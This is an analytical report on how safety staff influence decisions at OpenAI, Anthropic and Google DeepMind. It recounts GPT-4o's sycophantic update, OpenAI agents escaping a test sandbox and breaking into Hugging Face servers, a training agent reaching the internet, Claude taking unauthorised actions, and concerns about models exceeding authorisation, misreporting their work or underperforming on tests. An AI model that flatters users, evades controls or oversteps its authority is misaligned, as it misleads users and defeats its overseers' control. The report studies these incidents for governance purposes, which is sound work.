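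OpenAI kept reorganising that summer. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

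As with Microsoft's reorganisation in 2014, these mergers may let safety researchers hear about a new model earlier. But a separate team has a leader whose job includes asking for chips and complaining when they don't arrive. After a merger, one executive divides the chips between making models safer and making them more capable, and may settle any disagreement without anyone else hearing about it.

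### Why the method survived

By August 2024 several of the people behind InstructGPT had left OpenAI. Christiano left in 2021 and Leike in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) names Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman among the later departures. Their departures did not threaten RLHF at OpenAI. The method was public, other staff knew how to use it, and customers would have noticed within days if the company had gone back to models that answered a question with more questions.

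The Superalignment budget had none of these protections. Its benefits were years away and might never appear. Someone had to defend it every quarter against teams that could use the same chips on the next product, and after November 2023 the person best placed to do that was gone. It also required far more computing. RLHF used less than 2 percent as much computing as had gone into one model, while the pledge was for 20 percent of all the computing the company had secured.

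Other mandates may last longer, since few sponsors lose their influence as suddenly as Sutskever did after voting to fire the chief executive. A sponsor on better terms with Altman might also have obtained more. Still, one source said the shortages began before then, and a budget that depends on one executive's standing is fragile even without a boardroom revolt. A firmer promise would have specified how many chips the team would get each quarter and named someone outside the research department to check that it received them.

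The researchers' ideas survived in RLHF, which changed how OpenAI trains its models and made them more truthful for a very large number of people. Whether this counts as influence depends on whose influence we mean, but anyone who cares mainly about the product should count it as a success. It may have done more good than a well-funded team whose work nobody used.

But RLHF did little to help the alignment team get expensive resources. Leike had invented a method that the company depended on, and he still couldn't get the chips for the problem he thought was more important. He couldn't threaten to take RLHF away, and it isn't clear that OpenAI owed him anything for it. The people who now run the method can also tune it for whatever the company wants from its models, including answers that please users too much.

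## OpenAI's release decisions in 2025 and 2026

The Superalignment team lost an argument over chips, but releases at OpenAI follow a separate written procedure, in which safety staff advise and the chief executive decides. In April 2025 the company released a ChatGPT update despite its testers' doubts and withdrew it within days. In 2026 it twice paused training work on its most capable models, and soon afterwards dismissed three safety researchers.

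### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules. It still used the framework to rate a new model that September.

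Before a release, staff test how much the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and research that makes AI more capable, and they report the results. A model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Staff must then write a second report on the safeguards against such harm and how well they work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from different parts of the company.

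| Body | Role | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reads the reports and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards | No |
| Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | Yes |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | Yes, by delaying it |
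| Full board | Can reverse a decision or order a different course | Yes |

Under the framework, company leaders can decide without the advisory group, so the group can't "filibuster" a release by never finishing its review. Leaders also appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms and choose whether to reappoint them. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

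The advisory group still has some power. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. A chief executive who releases a model against the group's advice therefore leaves a record that colleagues can read and the board can ask about. An adviser can have a fair amount of influence if leaders want to avoid creating that record.

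The committee has more formal power than the Safety Advisory Group but is further from the work. OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board in 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that it could delay a launch over safety concerns. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases, so it gets much of its information from the people whose decisions it oversees. The framework doesn't describe a way for the Safety Advisory Group to take a rejected recommendation to the committee. The group's members could use OpenAI's general procedure for raising concerns, but that is mainly for suspected violations of the framework, and a chief executive who overrules the group hasn't violated it.

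The people in these posts have also changed often. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had started Facebook's Responsible AI team, took over OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2024. By April 2025 Quiñonero had left the post to become a self-described "intern" on a healthcare team. The newsletter Obsolete reported the move and said that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months and that OpenAI had not published the other members' names. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

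In August 2026, after the dispute over whether Preparedness still existed, OpenAI said it had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. According to Constantin, all of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Specialists may well judge their own subjects better this way. But a model that is slightly worrying in all three areas might be judged "probably fine" in each, so it matters a lot whether Jain or the Safety Advisory Group considers the three risks together.

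The definition of severe harm also excludes most of what goes wrong with a chatbot. A chatbot that finds strangers' addresses from holiday photographs would hurt people one at a time, so it would probably never reach the Safety Advisory Group under these rules. OpenAI published this version of the framework on 15 April 2025, and within two weeks the company had a serious problem with ChatGPT that the framework did not cover.

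### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how an update made ChatGPT more flattering. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

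Each change had looked good when engineers tested it separately. A simplified formula with invented numbers shows how that can happen:

```
score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval
```

Suppose training scores each answer by a weighted average of its quality and users' approval, where w is the weight on approval. An honest answer has a quality of 8 and an approval of 5, while a flattering answer has a quality of 6 and an approval of 9. If one change raises w from 0 to 0.2, the honest answer still scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. A second change that also raises w by 0.2 looks equally harmless when tested alone. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

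OpenAI then had several chances to notice the problem before the release.

- **Automated tests** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. None of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to follow progress and not to stop releases.
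- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, in what the company called "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few people had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It did not name who made the decision.

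OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the release even though it felt odd to testers is easier to defend than it now looks, because the testers had not identified the flaw and a company that cancelled every release that felt odd to somebody would release very little. How much weight the testers' feelings deserved depends on how often such feelings had been right before. OpenAI hasn't published that record and may not have kept one.

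A stronger criticism is that OpenAI relied on an experiment that was bound to mislead it. When Facebook tested its first "bad for the world" model, the News Feed got better and visits fell, so managers could at least see a real conflict between quality and visits. Flattery, however, makes the product worse in a way that people enjoy, at least for a few days. The harm therefore appeared as a benefit in the A/B test, and testing more users would only have made the result look more certain.

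Some of the company's researchers were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance, which are close to the problem that users ran into. OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The researchers were free to study these subjects, but their work had not become part of the release process, so the people deciding on the launch had no test result from them to consider. An early sycophancy test might have done more than another warning, because it would have shown a bad result alongside the good ones.

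OpenAI acted quickly after releasing the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong with the model's behaviour, and that night staff changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The testers had the same evidence on Thursday, when it didn't stop the launch, but by Monday users were complaining too. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of the testers' influence.

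### The promise to block launches over behaviour

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It would also require explicit approval of the model's behaviour before each launch. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and stop assuming that small updates needed little explanation.

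This is a substantial promise, because safety staff at Facebook and elsewhere tended to lose arguments when they had only a prediction and the other side had measured results. If a tester's judgement can count against a good A/B test, staff who object no longer have to turn every concern into a metric first.

OpenAI wrote that "we commit to blocking launches" but did not specify who "we" are. It could mean that a senior tester can withhold approval and the product team has to escalate, which would be a veto. It could also mean that the testers' comments go to the same executive as before, who now has permission to take them more seriously. That is a leadership mandate, and a new executive or a tight deadline could weaken it without anybody changing the policy.

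OpenAI could show which reading is correct by logging every launch in which testers objected but the experiments looked good, along with the decision and the reason for it. If the product team had won all of twenty such cases, the promise would not mean much, but a few delays would be enough to show that it did.

One possible example is from September 2026, when OpenAI held back a new model over concerns that it might exceed what a user had authorised or misreport what it had done. Both are problems of behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge, so in 2025 OpenAI might have treated them as something to monitor rather than fix before release. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British academics. Fazl Barez, of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision but said outsiders needed a way to find out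 how the company had reached it. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also said that after a new model worked around controls more than once, it had stopped its own staff from using the model until it had built better monitoring.

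On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to the July incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, one level above High. According to eWeek, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

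The April 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified strong enough safeguards. The August pause was at least consistent with that rule. The rule was 16 months old, so nobody could say that someone in safety had invented it to stop this project. People also agree to a limit much more readily when it is written early, before they know whose work it will interrupt.

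The framework's weakness is that OpenAI decides when the safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group must assess such safeguards, but the chief executive makes the decision.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had checked its repair of the gap and attacked the system again to look for others. Training resumed on 1 October,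 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI's explanation for the September pause refers to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote. The agent had shown that this assumption was false.

 

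If safety staff write down the conditions that must hold for a project to be safe, they can point to the document when one of them no longer holds, instead of having to win a new argument about how worried everyone should be.

Little is public about who inside OpenAI argued for either pause. Safety staff supplied some of the evidence. Two OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the investigation of the July incident, and the company had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to carry out an independent audit. METR published a detailed report in late August. It is unclear whether the audit was decisive or whether leaders had already decided in July and used it to work out the details.

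The pauses left expensive chips idle or doing other work for 11 days in the middle of a race with Anthropic and Google. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause set it back competitively. The pauses resemble Microsoft's halt in 2002 in that both companies gave up time that their product teams badly wanted.

Both pauses also followed a public embarrassment and had the support of company leaders. An OpenAI policy paper noted that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the rapid progress of AI called for "extreme caution". A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's servers has legal, commercial and political reasons to be careful, most of which would apply even without a safety team. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will make a large sacrifice when they agree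 with the advice. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when leaders disagree, and the GPT-4o update is still the better-documented case of that.

Advice can still matter when leaders are already willing to act, because a frightened executive may know that something has to stop without knowing what, or for how long. In September OpenAI stopped more than the one faulty training run and set conditions for restarting. Technical staff must have helped decide what to stop and what the conditions should be, and those choices probably affected safety more than the decision to pause. This influence lasts only as long as leaders want help, and the next request for a pause may come when nothing has gone wrong in public.

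### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the day training resumed, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

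Each gave a different account of the reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR. According to Korbak, the head of safety called a meeting and said the company no longer trusted Korbak, and a security guard then took Korbak's badge. Korbak said OpenAI explained aloud, but not in writing, that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

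Wang said OpenAI's reason was access to an executive's email. By Wang's account, the company had granted the access for recruiting, and the IT department never finished removing it after Wang asked them to when it was no longer needed. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

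The three also denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a technology news site that had published an article on how hard the model might be to monitor. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

OpenAI rejected this account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the July incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of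 trust.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. OpenAI has good reasons for strict rules, since its researchers handle information about models that can break into well-defended computers, and those rules apply to safety staff too. Employers also often avoid discussing individual dismissals in public. But the three gave specific accounts under their own names, while OpenAI's was general. Wang's explanation has nothing to do with METR, which suggests either that there were separate violations or that the company was looking for reasons.

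The effect on everyone else depends less on who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, other researchers who talk to outside auditors still don't know which message, file or conversation led to Korbak's dismissal. The sensible response is to share less, check everything with a lawyer and let someone else deal with METR. The letter describes colleagues as already afraid to speak up. The three are not neutral witnesses, but one would expect such fear after any dismissal for an unexplained breach of trust.

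Safety researchers are particularly exposed to this accusation. A product engineer can go for years without discussing unreleased models with anyone outside the company, but a researcher who works with an auditor has to do it every week and judge each time how much to share. A borderline decision looks like initiative to company leaders who are on good terms with the researcher, but it can look like misconduct to leaders who are not. A researcher with no veto depends on good relations with those leaders for influence, so losing their trust means losing both influence and the job.

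Data protection officers in Europe have some legal protection from dismissal. Whistleblower laws mainly help people who report a danger or a violation, but Korbak described ordinary contact with an auditor that OpenAI had brought in. The board's Safety and Security Committee could ask someone who doesn't report to the chief executive to examine the dismissals, and could publish as much of the result as confidentiality allows. If the violations were serious, publishing the result would also help OpenAI, because its remaining researchers would know what counts as a violation.

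The timing fits poorly with strategic contingencies theory. After July, uncontrolled agents were among OpenAI's most urgent problems, so the theory implies that the people who understood them should have been unusually powerful. Safety work may have become more powerful, since OpenAI stopped training twice in two months. But the theory is about departments, and a department can gain influence while some of its members lose their jobs. Those who remain may then use that influence more carefully.

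### New reviews and outside assessors

OpenAI changed its procedures during this dispute. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September during the second pause, argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

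In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A model must now pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

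The earlier reviews fill a gap, because a review just before launch would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents were still in testing. The preparedness rules already covered some models before release, but a mandatory check between stages gives safety staff a set time to object while a model is still inside the company.

Some of the new controls don't depend on anyone's standing in the company. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. Like Google's compiler check, this works even after the person who would have objected no longer works there. But it only works for rules that engineers can express precisely. No automatic check would have stopped the GPT-4o update in April 2025, because OpenAI hadn't yet written a release test for flattery.

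OpenAI kept working with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. The most specific fear expressed in the letter has therefore not come true, though the letter may have helped to prevent it.

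Outside assessors don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, so they can say things an employee might hesitate to say. But they still depend on the company for access and on employees to tell them where to look. An assessor who asks a researcher what worries them about the next model will learn more if the researcher knows which answers are safe to give.

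## Written safety policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Such a framework puts leadership's mandate in writing, so safety staff can quote it to an executive who has lost interest. But leaders can also rewrite it, and Anthropic's went through eight versions in less than three years.

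### Anthropic's policy and its officer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. Suppose tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company's computers were not yet secure enough to keep thieves from copying it. A safety researcher would not have to argue that this was serious enough to justify a pause, because the company had already agreed that it was.

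Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided the decisions as follows.

- **The officer** approved training and release decisions covered by the policy, settled questions about what it meant, and received reports of violations.
- **The chief executive and the officer together** made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough.
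- **The board** approved changes to the policy. It also had to hear about a decision to go ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, but its consent was not a condition.
- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust**, a body of outside trustees, received the same information and advised on changes to the policy. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock.

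On paper, this gave the officer more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. But the policy had no rule for what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed.

Who serves as the officer matters as much as the policy's wording. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer. A chief executive can't easily ignore a cofounder's warnings. But Kaplan also helped lead the research that produced the models, so he had a stake in the decision. The safety researchers who ran the tests had no veto and had to persuade him.

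Staff could report a suspected violation to the officer anonymously, or go to the board if the complaint was about the officer. In March 2026 the company published a longer policy on reporting and retaliation, which it had introduced internally the month before. Anthropic (2026) says the new policy added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could be the most useful part, since an employee who notices something odd often isn't sure it breaks a rule and doesn't want to accuse a colleague.

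Anthropic has admitted to some violations of its safety policy. A 2024 review found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard.

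A safety team can't put much trust in a rule that may change just before it applies, although Anthropic called the May revision minor and rushing tests probably makes them worse.

### The February 2026 rewrite

A much larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models.

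Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise to pause development. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, published in Time, reports that the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Kaplan told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the world may be no safer, and the people who worried least will build the most capable models. This is a serious argument that a safety researcher could accept in good faith.

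The company also thought its tests had stopped giving clear answers, and a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

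Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit that audited OpenAI, told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The condition about competitors also weakens the promise to delay, most of all when the race is close, because an executive who wants to go ahead can nearly always point to a rival close behind.

The rewrite changed what safety staff have to prove. Under the old policy, a researcher had to show that a model had reached a given level and that the protections required at that level were missing. Now the researcher may have to argue about how much risk is too much and how far the company is ahead of its competitors, which is a question for people who follow the market.

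Some later revisions strengthened outside scrutiny. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. It also required the company to brief the Trust regularly. Anthropic can no longer choose its reviewers alone, which makes the reviews more independent. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could pause development even when the policy did not require it, which became important in November.

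### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles Anthropic's early policy. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. When tests suggest that a model is approaching a level, staff write a plan that a governance body must approve. The February 2025 version names three such bodies.

- **The AGI Safety Council** studies risks from very capable AI and periodically reviews how the framework is working. Shane Legg, a cofounder and the company's chief AGI scientist, leads it.
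- **The Responsibility and Safety Council** checks research and projects against Google's AI principles. In 2025 its chairs were the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and Helen King, a senior director of responsibility.
- **The Trust and Compliance Council** belongs to Google as a whole.

If a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google can make it generally available only after the "appropriate" body has found the safety case adequate. This is formally a veto, but the framework gives the three councils as examples and doesn't rank them. It also doesn't specify who chooses the appropriate body, who settles disagreements between councils, or whether the chief executive can overrule a refusal.

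The chairs are also mostly senior executives. As with Anthropic's officer, a refusal from them would carry more weight, but they are less detached from the business.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the New York City Council on 5 October that he had wanted to stop Google from signing a deal with the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). He sent Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. By Turner's account, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

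This is one former employee's account, and the decision may have belonged to people above Hassabis. It suggests that Turner could get a detailed objection to the right person, which many of the ethics workers in earlier studies could not. But nothing obliged the company to wait for an answer. The Pentagon deal was a customer contract, not a new model, so the framework's approval step may not have applied.

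### The restriction on Gemini 4 Argon

In late September 2026, Google decided to release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts for now, because hackers might misuse it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes the company's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukçuoğlu, as writing that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach."

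Google presumably gave up some sales by holding back its best model, which a company in a race doesn't do lightly. Safety staff must have supplied much of the evidence for that decision. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment under the framework, testing by outside organisations and a section on whether the model deliberately underperformed when it recognised a test. It also covers the Fairwind Program, a trusted-access scheme. But the report doesn't show whether there was an internal argument or who used the tests to win it. Google hasn't published a council's recommendation or said whether any product team objected.

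The government's role is also unclear. Google said it gave the US government early access to Argon voluntarily. But three months earlier, on 12 June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis from October 2026. Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls the June episode a White House shutdown.

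No safety team or executive at Anthropic ordered that withdrawal, and no written policy required it. Google's executives would have known about it when they planned Argon's release, and a company with a model that is good at hacking has an obvious reason to restrict it before an official does. Safety staff may have wanted the same restriction for their own reasons. The case shows that Google will hold back a valuable model, but it provides little evidence of what its councils could achieve without outside pressure.

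### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers left Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026 with public warnings. The resignation that drew the most attention was that of Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher who had also worked at OpenAI and who left Anthropic in early September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

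Hubinger's reply is better evidence about freedom to speak at Anthropic than the resignation is. Hubinger agreed in public with a harsh critic while holding one of the company's main safety posts, and so had more to lose than someone who had left. The reply doesn't show that a junior employee could do the same, because a senior researcher with an outside reputation could find another job quickly, and dismissing one that week would have looked terrible.

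Coxon then testified voluntarily at the same New York City Council hearing as Turner. He said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. An auditor could test the claim about code by comparing a sample of code changes with the records of who reviewed them.

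Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Logan Graham, answering for Anthropic, told the council that the company welcomed "smart regulation", that getting AI wrong would have real consequences, and that companies had to work relentlessly on the science of reducing the risks. None of the remarks Izaguirre quotes addresses Coxon's claim about unchecked code.

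The speaker of the council also asked each company to put a number on the worst case, and none of the representatives could. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to quantify risk, but the August report described it in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". An invented percentage would have been no better, but a safety researcher will find it hard to stop a launch by arguing that the risk has risen from "very low" to "low".

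Reporting channels would not have helped Coxon much, because he objected to the direction of the whole industry and Anthropic's policy permitted most of what he opposed. Employees can report a breach of the rules confidentially, but if they think the rules are too weak, they have to persuade the people who wrote them or leave.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development should slow down. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the sudden acceleration of AI since the summer as his reason, which would have worried Anthropic's leaders even if Coxon had not resigned.

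### Anthropic's pause of 30 November

Anthropic had begun to give things up before that essay. By 1 September it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, and that each reassigned team had security criteria to meet. The halt in feature development closely resembles Microsoft's in 2002, on a much smaller scale, and is the clearest sacrifice by product teams at Anthropic because everyone could see which work had stopped.

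The November announcement had two parts, which news reports sometimes treated as one. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next generation of models. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

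Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that six weeks was a very substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day, so investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a great loss. They may have thought that a careful company was less likely to suffer a disaster or a government ban. If so, the delay did less commercial harm than it appeared to.

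The staff moves may matter more than the six weeks. Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Unlike OpenAI's pledge of computing power to Superalignment, these moves were already under way when Anthropic announced them.

Amodei said the decision was proactive and did not follow a security incident or a credible fear of one, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No report mentions a government order, a ruling by the Responsible Scaling Officer, or a model that had crossed a threshold, and Amodei presented the launch pause as a voluntary practice. Since version 3.1, the company has not needed a rule in order to pause, or had to satisfy one before resuming.

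Safety staff had been putting pressure on Anthropic, some of it from outside. Several prominent researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic recruits partly on its reputation for caution, so this was a business problem as well as a moral one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many employees joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

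Anthropic's safety researchers can therefore put pressure on the company by leaving, but it is hard to use that pressure to influence a particular launch. Nobody has published an account of what safety staff asked for in November or what they failed to get. Most likely, Amodei made the decision, and their reasons were among his.

The pause also came with a small experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait would give safety staff two weeks to study the model before it starts to speed up work on its successor. Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

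Critics thought this was too modest. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably a deal with China. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. No amount of influence would let a safety team inside one company settle that dispute.

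### Laws and codes

GovAI notes that the company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The law may therefore now require companies to follow a version of the voluntary policies that their safety staff helped write in 2023.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in specifying how a company should organise itself internally. It is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must assign responsibility for severe risks at several levels, from board oversight down to the managers who handle them. At least one executive must support and monitor this work, and that person must not also run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development.

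The code also requires signatories to give these people adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information. "Adequate" is open to interpretation, but under such a rule, a team like Superalignment at OpenAI could at least have told the managers who refused it chips that a regulator might ask whether it had enough computing power.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fine is trivial for Anthropic or Google, but a researcher who finds that a release would violate the framework can now take the problem to the legal department, whose objections are harder to ignore.

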